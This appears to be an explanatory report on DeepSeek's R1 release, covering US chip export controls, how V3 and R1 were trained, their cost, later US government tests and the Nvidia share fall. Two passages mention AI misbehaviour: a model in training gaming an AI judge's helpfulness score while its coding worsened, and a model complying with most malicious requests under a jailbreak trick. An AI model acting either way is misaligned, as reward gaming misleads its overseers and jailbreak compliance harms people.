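# The DeepSeek R1 release of January 2025 and how the United States reacted to a rival's unexpected AI progress

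## What was believed about Chinese AI before January 2025

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a small company in the Chinese city of Hangzhou, released an AI model named R1 and let anyone download it. R1 came close to the best American models on tests of mathematics, programming and reasoning, and DeepSeek had reportedly spent only a few million dollars on training. A week later Nvidia, the American company whose chips most AI developers use, lost more market value in a single day than any company had before. Politicians in Washington began to argue about whether their controls on chip sales to China had failed.

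The release would have caused much less alarm if people had expected it. In 2023 and 2024, both Chinese and American executives generally believed that China trailed the United States by about two years and that a shortage of advanced chips would make it hard to catch up.

### Language models and the chips they need

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Its predictions depend on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. To train the model, a developer runs a huge quantity of text through it and adjusts these numbers until the predictions become good. The developer pays for this training once per model, on top of the cost of earlier experiments and failed attempts. Running the finished model, called inference, costs little per answer, but the developer pays for every answer.

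R1 is an open-weight model, which means that anyone may download and run it. Some other developers keep their weights secret and sell access to the model. R1 is also a reasoning model, trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers. DeepSeek built it on V3, a general model from December 2024. A cheaper way to acquire some of a strong model's ability is to train another model on its outputs, which is called distillation.

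Outsiders never had a very clear idea of what all this cost. In *The Madness of High-Flyer*, an interview with DeepSeek's founder for a Chinese business outlet, Yu (2023) put the price of getting started at 50 million yuan (about $7 million) and that of a single training run at about 10 million yuan. Later in the interview, Yu suggested that nobody could enter the field for less than $300 million. The 10 million yuan and $300 million figures may both be reasonable, since the first covers a single run and the second presumably covers the chips, staff and experiments behind it, but people used "the cost of a model" for either.

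Developers agreed much more about compute, the processing power used to train or run a model. Models had improved fairly predictably as developers gave them more of it, so whoever could buy the most and best chips looked likely to have the best models. *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, later described it as conventional wisdom that American firms led in part because they could spend enormous sums on Nvidia hardware.

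China depended on the same hardware. In October 2022 CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* cited an estimate that Nvidia made 95 per cent of all AI chip sales in China. Part of the reason was CUDA, Nvidia's programming software. Customers who left Nvidia also had to give up CUDA and solve many hard software problems that it already handled. American companies designed nearly all the chips, so if chips decided who led in AI, the United States seemed able to hold China back by restricting their sale.

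### The export controls, 2022 to January 2025

The Biden administration acted on that reasoning on 7 October 2022 with a new rule on chip sales to China. A few weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said that the country needed "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI, and CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* treats that remark as the starting point of the policy. The legal grounds were military. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the text of a later rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, argues that AI models trained on advanced chips could help China design and use weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems. The 2022 rule covered every buyer in China because earlier attempts to sell to Chinese companies but not to the Chinese military had worked badly, as shell companies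 passed the chips on.

The 2022 rule covered only chips that could perform at least 300 trillion operations per second and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. It included the data-exchange threshold because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once, and the chips must constantly swap results. Sellers needed a licence for any chip that met both thresholds, and officials told them to expect a refusal. The administration also restricted chip-design software, chipmaking machines and the components of those machines to stop China from simply making its own replacements. The 2022 CSIS analysis described the aim as "strangling with an intent to kill".

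Within months, Nvidia had designed chips to get around the two-part test. It modified its restricted A100 and H100 chips by slowing the connections between chips, and sold the new versions in China as the A800 and H800. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, gives the reduced speed as 400 gigabytes per second for both chips, while *Where the Chips Fall* gives 300 for the H800. At either speed, the H800 was outside the rule and legal to sell in China, and DeepSeek later used it.

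Goodrich (2025), in *Beyond the Headlines on DeepSeek's Sputnik Moment*, writes that DeepSeek was free to acquire the workaround chips for a year, from October 2022 to October 2023. The period was probably shorter for the H800. The Congressional Research Service traces that chip to a Reuters report of March 2023, and the rule that closed the loophole came out on 17 October and took effect on 17 November, so Chinese companies could buy it for about eight months at most.

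The October 2023 rule dropped the test of connection speed. By then the Bureau of Industry and Security believed that the modified chips could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability", according to a guide to the change from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Regulators now considered a chip's total processing performance, that performance divided by the chip's area, and whether the chip was designed for data centres. A data-centre chip needed a full licence if its total processing performance reached 4,800, or if it reached 1,600 and was high enough relative to the chip's area. The rule also covered 43 more countries and the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Rhodium Group's *All In US Places a Big Bet with October 17 Controls* (2023) summarised the message to chip designers as "don't even bother". Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, said that if Nvidia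 redesigned another chip for Chinese AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day."

In November 2023 Nvidia announced the H20, a version of the H100 with fewer processing cores but very fast memory, which made it weak for training and rather good for inference. In January 2025 Nvidia could still legally sell the H20 to China, but not the H200, a full-strength chip with better memory than the H100.

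The export controls had other gaps. They could not recall chips that had already reached China, and CSET expected Chinese firms to rely on their stockpiles for a while. Those firms could also rent computing time from cloud companies abroad. *Where the Chips Fall* reported that smugglers were moving chips too, sometimes in orders worth more than $100 million. In September 2023, the Chinese electronics company Huawei had begun selling a phone with a Chinese-made processor more advanced than the controls were supposed to permit. This should have warned people in Washington that they could not reliably predict Chinese engineering.

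The administration responded with more rules. In December 2024 it restricted the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need and blacklisted 140 more Chinese entities. On 15 January 2025, five days before R1 came out, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. Close partners needed no licenses, a large middle group faced caps on how much computing power it could import, and a bottom tier that included China could expect to be refused licenses.

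### How far behind China seemed

Sullivan had asked for a large lead without saying how large the existing one was. People outside government were more willing to estimate it, and for most of 2023 and 2024 they put it at two years or a little more.

Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, said at Harvard in October 2023 that China was "a couple years behind" and short of chips and good Chinese-language training data, the Harvard Gazette (2023) reported. He added that China would win in the end. After a recent trip to China, he put the gap at "two to three years" in an interview that was on his website by May 2024. In *Chinese firms lag behind US peers in AI development ‘by two years’*, Le reported that Joe Tsai, the chairman of the Chinese company Alibaba, gave a similar estimate in April 2024 and admitted that the chip restrictions had "definitely affected" the company.

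Some people in American politics opposed regulating AI at home on the grounds that China would overtake the United States. Helen Toner of CSET used the belief that China was behind to answer them, arguing in *Foreign Affairs* in June 2023 that their fear was overblown because Chinese language models lagged and relied heavily on American research. CSET's *The Illusion of China’s AI Prowess* summarises the argument. The belief also had roots in an older generalisation about the two countries. The Diplomat's *China’s DeepSeek Is America’s AI Sputnik Moment* describes it as a technology industry saying that Americans take an idea from zero to one and the Chinese take it from one to a hundred.

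By the autumn of 2024, some estimates of China's lag were much lower. Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China who now ran the Chinese model developer 01.AI, said in September that the top Chinese models were six to nine months behind and the weaker ones about fifteen, according to NBC Chicago. In October he put the gap at five months. TMTPost's *Top LLMs in China and the U.S. Only 5 Months Apart* (2024) shows where that figure probably came from. Lee was launching a model that had just passed OpenAI's GPT-4o on a public ranking, five months after the release of the May 2024 version it was compared with. The ranking was based on blind votes by users, a fairly soft measure of ability, and Lee had a commercial interest in promoting his model. Still, his estimate turned out to be more accurate than the two-year figure.

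Schmidt also changed his mind. In November 2024 he told another Harvard audience that the United States was now falling behind China (The Harvard Crimson, 2024). The true American lead is unlikely to have gone from two or three years to below zero between the two statements. More likely, nobody had a good way to measure the gap, and a well-informed person could hold either view depending on which models he had seen lately. The estimates also measured different things, since the best Chinese laboratory could be months behind while the typical one was years behind. The two-year figure therefore deserved much less confidence than it got.

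### DeepSeek and the people who had noticed it

DeepSeek came out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that uses computer models to choose its trades. Liang Wenfeng, who had studied AI at Zhejiang University, founded the fund in 2015, and by 2021 it had grown to 100 billion yuan. Liang spent some of the proceeds on computing clusters. Yu describes a first cluster of 1,100 graphics processors, the chips used for AI, that cost about 200 million yuan. The second, in 2021, cost a billion yuan and held about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100s. High-Flyer bought them all well before the US export controls, and before ChatGPT was released. Yu also passed on a report that no more than five companies in China had over 10,000 such processors, and a common belief that training a large model from scratch required at least 10,000 A100s.

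Few people thought this was significant. One of Liang's business partners remembered a nerdy man with a terrible haircut talking about a 10,000-chip cluster, and said, "We didn't take him seriously" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Liang told Yu that trading alone would have needed only a few cards and that he got the rest mainly out of curiosity. In 2023 he set up DeepSeek as a separate company with the stated aim of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to match people across a wide range of tasks. DeepSeek put research ahead of products and had no plans to raise money, so investors and journalists had little reason to follow it.

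Specialists began to pay attention in May 2024, when DeepSeek released a model named V2. DeepSeek charged one yuan, about 14 US cents, to process a million tokens (the fragments of text that a model works with). This was around a seventieth of the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, and ByteDance, Alibaba and other large Chinese companies soon cut their own prices. V2 was cheaper largely because of its design. A language model holds intermediate results for all the text so far in memory as it writes, and DeepSeek had found a way to compress them to between 5 and 13 per cent of the usual size. It also split the model into many specialised parts and used only a few of them for each token. This was original work on the basic architecture, which, according to the saying about zero and one, only Americans did.

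ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, a late 2024 article in a newsletter on Chinese technology, collects the early praise. The chief analyst at SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, thought DeepSeek's V2 paper might be the best of the year. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American developer Anthropic, expected Chinese models to matter as much as Chinese drones and electric cars. After DeepSeek showed a preview version of R1 in November 2024, ChinaTalk called the company "the Chinese AI lab to watch". This information was public two months before the panic, but it had reached only a small readership.

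The same article includes a translated interview from July 2024 in which Liang is surprisingly frank about his difficulties. He estimated that the best Chinese developers needed about four times as much compute as the international leaders to get the same result, and attributed half of that gap to model design and training methods and half to less efficient use of data. He repeated the common estimate of a gap of "one or two years", though he thought the deeper gap was between originality and imitation. He said money was no obstacle, but "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". A reader in 2024 could have taken this as support for the export controls and also as a warning about them, since they gave a company under that pressure a strong reason to use its compute more efficiently.

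The number of chips DeepSeek had was already in dispute. The public figure was 10,000 Nvidia A100s, but ChinaTalk quoted Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, who guessed that the company had more than 50,000 chips from Nvidia's next generation, Hopper. That family includes the legal H800 and H20 as well as the banned H100. If Patel's guess was right, DeepSeek was a much larger operation than it looked.

Many people who write about AGI worry about a first-mover advantage, in which the first country to build it gains lasting power over the others. A government that suddenly found its rival close to AGI might therefore assume the worst and act at once, in the extreme case with a preventive attack, the use of force now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. But the surprise would also suggest that the government's own estimates were poor, which is a reason to find out more before doing anything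 irreversible. In January 2025 the United States had a modest surprise about a rival's AI progress, and its response is some evidence of which reaction is more likely.

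## What DeepSeek released and what it cost

DeepSeek released several models on 20 January 2025. The main one was R1, which its licence lets anyone use, change or resell. DeepSeek also released R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner, and six much smaller models made by training open models from Alibaba and Meta on R1's outputs. It published an unusually detailed paper on its methods but did not release the training data.

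The cost figure that alarmed people, about $5.6 million, comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), not the R1 paper. The report had been public since late December, and the figure covers only V3, not the further training that produced R1.

### How DeepSeek built V3

Like V2, V3 uses a design called a mixture of experts. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. The model contains large sets of small networks, called experts, and a scoring step compares each token with every expert in a set. The few experts with the highest scores process the token, along with a shared expert that processes every token. The arithmetic needed for training grows with the number of parameters used for each token, so V3 could have the capacity of a very large model but cost about as much to train as a medium-sized one.

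The scoring step tends to send most tokens to a few experts, which leaves the chips holding the others idle. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven loads to the training objective, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek added an adjustable offset to each expert's score. After every training step, the software slightly lowers the offset for overloaded experts and raises it for underloaded ones. The offset affects which experts the model picks, but not how much their outputs count.

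DeepSeek also saved on chips by doing much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take less memory and run faster than the usual 16-bit ones. It saved more by scheduling the work so that chips exchanged data while computing, which was particularly useful on the H800, with its slowed connections. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens in less than two months, using 2,048 of these chips.

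Little of this was new in principle. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (Mercer, Spillard and Martin, 2025), a paper from Britain's Alan Turing Institute, traces the mixture-of-experts design to a Google translation model of 2020 and notes that DeepSeek had published its own variant in January 2024. *A "DeepSeek Moment"?* (Pajot, 2025), a memo for the French think tank IFRI, calls the result an optimisation of existing technology. That seems fair about the underlying techniques, but it may understate the engineering, since DeepSeek says nobody had previously shown that 8-bit training works on a model of this size.

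### How DeepSeek turned V3 into R1

DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason. In this method, a developer scores a model's attempts at a task and adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by Guo, Yang and colleagues, first describes R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from a version of V3 that had not yet been tuned to behave as an assistant.

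Each training step used 32 questions in subjects such as mathematics, programming and science, all with answers that a program could check. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question. A mathematical answer scored 1 if it matched the known answer and 0 if it did not, and computer code had to pass a set of tests. The model also earned a reward for putting its reasoning in the right place, ahead of the answer, but nothing in the scoring judged whether the reasoning was any good. The software then compared each attempt with the other attempts at the same question:

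advantage = (score − average score of the 16) ÷ (standard deviation of the 16 scores)

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and the reward for format is ignored, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the text of the right attempts somewhat more likely and that of the wrong ones somewhat less likely, with a limit on how much the model can change at once. The model learns nothing from a question if all 16 attempts are right or all are wrong, so training needs questions that the model gets right only some of the time. The older standard method needs a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict the scores. DeepSeek saved memory and compute by not using one.

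DeepSeek also avoided using another AI model to judge these answers, because a model in training tends to find and exploit the judge's flaws. DeepSeek had seen this in one run, where the helpfulness score from a judge model kept rising while the model being trained got worse at programming problems.

The main test was the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students. Mercer and colleagues, writing in early February 2025, report that R1-Zero's score on the 2024 problems rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed version of DeepSeek's paper that *Nature* published that September, gives a final score of 77.9 per cent. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised that to 86.7 per cent. The model also increasingly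 went back over its own steps. Its attempts grew longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent.

The checking was the most striking result in the paper because nobody had trained R1-Zero on examples of it. V3's training text, however, included a great deal of worked mathematics and code, and DeepSeek suggests that reinforcement learning picked out good solutions that the base model could already produce some of the time. Mercer and colleagues mention researchers who had tried similar methods two years earlier with much poorer results, presumably because their base models were weaker.

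R1-Zero mixed Chinese and English in the same answer and did poorly on ordinary requests. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to the raw V3 and trained it on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. It then repeated the reinforcement learning with an extra reward for keeping to one language. Next it had the resulting model answer a large number of questions and kept about 600,000 correct and readable solutions. It added 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other general tasks, and trained V3 on the whole collection. A last round of reinforcement learning covered both reasoning and general requests. DeepSeek used AI judges for the general requests, but only in the final 400 of the round's 1,700 steps.

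These extra stages improved usability much more than reasoning. On AlpacaEval, a test of how well a model answers everyday requests, the final R1 scored 87.6, compared with 24.7 for R1-Zero. On AIME it scored 79.8 per cent, barely above R1-Zero, and on graduate-level science questions it did slightly worse than R1-Zero.

Other groups could evidently do much the same. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released a reasoning model on the same day as R1 and reported a score of 77.5 per cent on AIME. Five days later, researchers in Hong Kong published a small-scale imitation of R1-Zero. They trained a model about a hundredth of V3's size on 8,000 mathematics problems and doubled its AIME score from 16.7 to 33.3 per cent.

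### R1 against o1

R1's main rival was o1, which OpenAI had previewed in September 2024 and released in full that December. DeepSeek's paper compares R1 with the 17 December version of o1. The scores below are percentages, except for those from Codeforces, which are player ratings similar to chess ratings.

| Test | Subject | V3 | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 39.2 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
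| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | 90.2 | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 59.1 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| MMLU | General academic knowledge | 88.5 | 90.8 | 91.8 |
| Codeforces | Programming contests | 1,134 | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software | 42.0 | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot | Editing code | 49.6 | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| SimpleQA | Obscure facts | 24.9 | 30.1 | 47.0 |

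The two models were level in mathematics. The AIME has 30 problems a year, so a 0.6-point lead on it is a fraction of one problem. R1 was a few points behind in science and well behind on questions about obscure facts.

DeepSeek tested R1 itself but took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports, because it had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China, so the test conditions may have differed. DeepSeek also admits that its filter for removing test questions from the training data could miss reworded copies. In a separate comparison on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous answers, R1 shared first place with o1 and a Google model on 24 January, after the site adjusted for style. Overall, R1 seems to have been roughly as good as o1 at problems with definite answers. It came out about four months after the public first saw o1, a shorter gap than the two years by which China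 was commonly thought to lag.

The difference in price was much larger than any difference in ability. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), a study by an economist at the Bank of Italy, lists what developers paid to use each model through its maker's own service. DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens. OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for the preview of o1 and kept those prices for the full version. Generating 10,000 tokens of reasoning would therefore cost about 2 cents with R1 and 60 cents with o1.

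OpenAI's price for o1 was 27 times the price of R1, but o1 did not necessarily cost 27 times as much to run. OpenAI had no close competitor for a while, so it could charge whatever margin its customers would accept. Anyone with enough chips could now offer R1, however, and Taboga points out that this tied R1's price to the cost of renting the hardware.

### Where the $5.6 million comes from

DeepSeek calculated that training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million chip-hours, or 180,000 per trillion. Teaching the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000 hours and the final tuning took 5,000, for a total of 2.788 million. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour for an H800 chip, that comes to $5.576 million. DeepSeek ran its own data centres, so this is an estimate of what the run would have cost someone renting the chips, not a bill that DeepSeek paid.

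A rough calculation suggests that the reported number of hours is plausible, although some people suspected it was false. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. For V3, that is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. To do this in 2.664 million chip-hours, each chip would have to average about 340 trillion operations a second. That is roughly a third of the H800's rated maximum with 16-bit numbers and a sixth with 8-bit ones, a level of efficiency that competent developers routinely reach.

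The problem was more how people interpreted the figure. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that the total excludes earlier research and trial experiments on the design, methods and data. That would also exclude any failed runs before the final one, although the final run never had to restart from an earlier point. Pajot adds salaries and infrastructure to the list of exclusions. V3's final tuning also used outputs from an early R1 model, and the 5,000 chip-hours counted for that tuning cannot have covered building the R1 model too.

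The hardware would have cost several times the widely reported training cost. High-Flyer's 2021 cluster cost about $14,000 per A100, including the surrounding equipment. At that price, 2,048 chips would cost nearly $29 million, and the newer H800 presumably cost more.

DeepSeek did not publish a cost for R1 until the *Nature* version in September 2025. Reinforcement learning for R1-Zero took 512 H800s about 198 hours, and training R1 took the same chips about 80 more. Preparing data used another 5,000 chip-hours, bringing the total to 147,000, or $294,000 at the same rent of $2 per chip-hour. CTV News' *China’s DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* called this much lower than the figures reported for American rivals. The comparison is misleading because those figures include the base model. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*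 correctly adds the $294,000 to the roughly $6 million for V3. On DeepSeek's own accounting, the two stages together cost about $5.9 million, excluding its first tests of the method on a smaller model.

Outside estimates of DeepSeek's total spending were far higher. Pajot cites SemiAnalysis's claim that DeepSeek had 10,000 of the banned H100s and its estimate of $1.6 billion in total investment, which he finds more plausible than $6 million. Alexandr Wang, the founder of the American data company Scale AI, said he believed DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s. Neither claim has public proof, and Wang's H100 count is five times SemiAnalysis's.

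The $1.6 billion and $5.6 million figures could both be right because they measure different things. The $1.6 billion is an estimate of DeepSeek's total investment in equipment, which would be used for many models and for answering users' questions. The $5.6 million is the rent on a fifth or less of that equipment for two months. A rival government that wanted to know how many organisations could produce the next R1 should have looked at the larger figure, since a newcomer would need the staff, the experiments and the chips before it could do a training run this cheaply.

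### How surprising the cost was

The proper comparison for V3's cost is with other single training runs. Taboga cites estimates from Stanford University's AI Index of $79 million for GPT-4, $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra and $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. V3 looks remarkably cheap beside any of these. But it was newer, and the compute needed to reach a given level of ability had been falling quickly for years as developers improved their methods.

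Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, measured that fall using more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months (plausible range: five to fourteen months). Halving every eight months is a 2.8-fold fall each year. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in a January 2025 essay that the current rate was about fourfold a year. The table applies both rates to the three American models, from each one's release (for Gemini, its announcement) to V3's release in December 2024.

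| Starting point | Estimated cost | Months before V3 | Predicted cost, halving every 8 months | Predicted cost, fourfold fall a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | $79 million | 21 | $13 million | $7 million |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | $192 million | 12 | $68 million | $48 million |
| Llama 3.1-405B | $170 million | 5 | $110 million | $95 million |

V3's $5.6 million cost is hardly surprising if the trend starts from GPT-4. It is less than half the central prediction but within the predicted range of about $4 million to $28 million. A steady fall in costs of about 4.5 times a year would account for the whole difference between GPT-4 and V3. If the trend starts from Llama instead, V3 cost about a twentieth of the predicted amount.

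V3 was clearly better than the original GPT-4, so the first row understates what DeepSeek achieved. The last row overstates it, because Llama 3.1 used all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, which made it expensive to train for its level of performance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, is probably the best starting point, since DeepSeek describes V3 as comparable to it. Amodei put Sonnet's training cost at a few tens of millions of dollars. If that means $30 million, six months of the trend would bring it down to between $15 million and $18 million, about three times what V3 cost.

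So V3 cost perhaps a half to a third of what a well-informed observer should have expected. This estimate is rough because the eight-month figure comes from tests of how well models predict text, which may not carry over to mathematics or programming, and the American costs are themselves estimates. Chips had also been getting better value, which would lower the predicted costs a little and make V3 less surprising still. A two- or threefold saving is good engineering, but on the existing trend costs fall by that much in about a year. It was more surprising that a Chinese company using restricted chips achieved the saving first.

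### The US government's tests of September 2025

Eight months after R1 came out, the US government published its own measurements. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 tests, some public and some that it had built privately with universities and other agencies. The DeepSeek models were R1, an update from May 2025 and V3.1, the newest. The American ones were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every test. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, a follow-up on a later Chinese model, gives the scores, in per cent:

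| Test | Subject | R1 | V3.1 | GPT-5 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | General academic knowledge | 87.5 | 89.0 | 89.8 | 90.2 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 72.6 | 79.3 | 86.9 | 78.8 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 58.3 | 77.6 | 91.9 | 66.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software | 25.4 | 54.8 | 63.0 | 66.7 |
| Cybench | Computer security | 16.7 | 40.0 | 73.5 | 46.9 |
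| CVE-Bench | Computer security | 26.7 | 36.7 | 65.6 | 66.7 |

R1's column is a poor measure of the gap in January, because GPT-5 came out seven months after R1. It is more useful as a check on DeepSeek's own claims. On graduate-level science, CAISI measured 72.6, close to DeepSeek's 71.5. On software repair, it measured only 25.4, about half of the 49.2 that DeepSeek had published. The scores probably differ because DeepSeek's test led the model through a fixed procedure, while CAISI had it work as an agent, choosing its own steps and using tools. DeepSeek acknowledged in its paper that R1 could not use tools. R1 had matched o1 at answering questions but was much weaker at carrying out long tasks.

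V3.1 and GPT-5 both came out in August 2025, so comparing them gives a fairer measure of the gap. They scored almost the same in general knowledge, but GPT-5 led by 8 points in science and 14 in mathematics, though V3.1 beat Opus 4 in mathematics. The best American models solved nearly twice as many computer security tasks as V3.1. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, summed up the results as "American AI dominates", which fits the security tests much better than the others.

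CAISI also compared prices and found that one American model, identified as GPT-5 mini in Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), cost 35 per cent less on average than V3.1 for similar performance across 13 tests. CAISI chose the American model that best supported its case, but that one model is enough to show that DeepSeek was no longer the cheapest way to reach that level of performance. Costs were falling several-fold a year for all developers, so DeepSeek's price lead was unlikely to last.

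The widest differences were in security. When testers used a common trick for bypassing a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for the American models. In DeepSeek's own earlier tests, R1 had given unsafe answers to 25.2 per cent of risky questions by itself and 8.5 per cent with the filter used on DeepSeek's website, compared with 9.0 per cent for o1. People who download R1 do not get this filter and would have to build their own. Even so, downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000 per cent since January.

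CAISI repeated the evaluation in 2026 with DeepSeek's V4 and judged it about eight months behind the best American models. NIST's scores were as uneven as before. V4 got 97 per cent on the competition mathematics test, against 100 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but only 44 per cent, against 78, on an unpublished software engineering test that CAISI had written.

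## The share-price fall of 27 January 2025 and its reversal

DeepSeek's cost figure for V3 had been public for a month, and R1 for a week, before either had an obvious effect on share prices. The table gives Nvidia's closing prices over the period, taken from the data site StatMuse. American exchanges were closed on 20 January, the day R1 came out.

| Date | Event | Nvidia's close | Change on the day |
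|---|---|---|---|
| 27 December | DeepSeek publishes the V3 report | $137.01 | −2.1% |
| 17 January | Last trading day before R1 | $137.71 | +3.1% |
| 21 January | First trading day after R1 | $140.83 | +2.3% |
| 23 January | Highest close of the week | $147.22 | +0.1% |
| 24 January | Meta announces its spending plan | $142.62 | −3.1% |
| 27 January | Technology shares fall sharply | $118.42 | −17.0% |
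| 28 January | Partial recovery | $128.99 | +8.9% |
| 31 January | OpenAI releases o3-mini | $120.07 | −3.7% |
| 3 February | Close below that of 27 January | $116.66 | −2.8% |

Nvidia's shares rose by 6.9 per cent in the first three trading days after R1 came out. That week President Trump announced a private venture to invest up to $500 billion in American AI infrastructure, which would need many Nvidia chips, and Nvidia overtook Apple as the most valuable listed company. Nvidia's shares then fell on Friday 24 January. This may have been an early reaction to R1, but it is hard to tell because the shares had moved by more on five other days since New Year.

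### How the news reached investors

Over the following weekend, far more people heard about DeepSeek. Its app overtook ChatGPT on Sunday 26 January as the most-downloaded free app in Apple's US store, according to *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao, 2025), an unpublished doctoral paper from Singapore Management University. American Google searches for "DeepSeek" climbed steadily after the release and peaked on 28 January. LeadDev's *How DeepSeek upended everything* (2025) describes a snowball effect on social media. In *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky*, Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez (2026) counted posts about five families of AI models by members of 17 Bluesky communities. The burst of posts about DeepSeek around R1's release was the largest for any of the five up to August 2026, and it faded quickly.

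A fund manager who would never read a technical report could see the app rankings and try the app. Taboga also attributes the delay to the time it took for adoption figures and outside analyses to circulate. The ranking was reasonable evidence that ordinary users liked the product, though it didn't show what V3 had cost to train. Investors could also infer from it that other investors were now hearing about DeepSeek. An investor who expects others to sell has a reason to sell first, regardless of his opinion of the model.

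The delay fits poorly with the view that share prices quickly reflect all public information. Most investors had either not seen the December figure or not considered what it might mean for chip sales.

### What fell, and by how much

Nvidia closed at $142.62 on Friday 24 January and at $118.42 on Monday 27 January. Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2024), a quarterly report to regulators, gives 24.49 billion shares outstanding in mid-November. The loss was therefore:

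($142.62 − $118.42) × 24.49 billion = $593 billion

News reports put Nvidia's loss in market value at about $560 billion to $600 billion, mainly because they use slightly different share prices. The figure in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap* fits the closing price of $118.58 given in NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*. The Washington Times (2025) attributes the $560 billion figure to Bloomberg, which probably calculated it before the market closed. Hourly data from StatMuse put the shares at about $119.72 at 12:30 p.m. in New York, which gives a loss of $561 billion. Many outlets rounded the loss to $600 billion.

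The loss was more than double the previous record, Nvidia's own $279 billion fall in September 2024. Such records depend heavily on a company's size, and Nvidia had been worth about $3.5 trillion the Friday before. In percentage terms, it was Nvidia's worst day since March 2020, early in the Covid pandemic.

Most American shares rose on 27 January. The Dow Jones index gained 0.7 per cent, according to *Tech stocks tank as Chinese AI competitor makes its debut* (Choe, 2025), while the S&P 500 lost 1.5 per cent because a few very large technology companies make up so much of it. The losses fell mainly on companies that supply AI computing. The table combines figures from Choe, Taboga, *AI Stock Rout* (Hansen and Alpert, 2025), Morningstar's *Tech Stocks Slide on Chinese AI Disruption* and the news report *DeepSeek’s rise spooks investors, threatens to upend AI* (2025).

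| Business | Change in share price on 27 January |
|---|---|
| Chip design | Broadcom −17.4%, Nvidia −17.0%, Arm −10.2% |
| Chip manufacture and chipmaking machines | TSMC −13.3%, ASM International −12%, BE Semiconductor −11%, ASML −7% |
| Investors in AI data centres | Oracle −13.8%, SoftBank −8.3% |
| Electricity and power equipment | Vistra −28%, GE Vernova −21.5%, Constellation Energy −20.8% |
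| Large American technology companies | Alphabet −4.2%, Microsoft −2.1%, Amazon +0.2%, Meta +1.9%, Apple +3.3% |
| Chinese technology companies | Alibaba +2.9%, Tencent +1.4%, Xiaomi +0.7% |

Shares in three electricity companies fell further than Nvidia's. One of them, Constellation, had said it would restart the Three Mile Island nuclear plant to supply power for Microsoft's data centres, and its share price had come to depend on demand of that kind. More ordinary utilities, such as Duke Energy and Southern, ended the day higher.

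Some of the fall probably had little to do with DeepSeek's engineering. Nvidia's shares had risen 239 per cent in 2023 and 171 per cent in 2024. The Dutch bank ING (2025) pointed to surveys in which professional investors named large American technology shares as the most crowded trade. When so many funds hold the same shares, bad news can produce many sellers and few buyers, and the price drops further than the news would justify.

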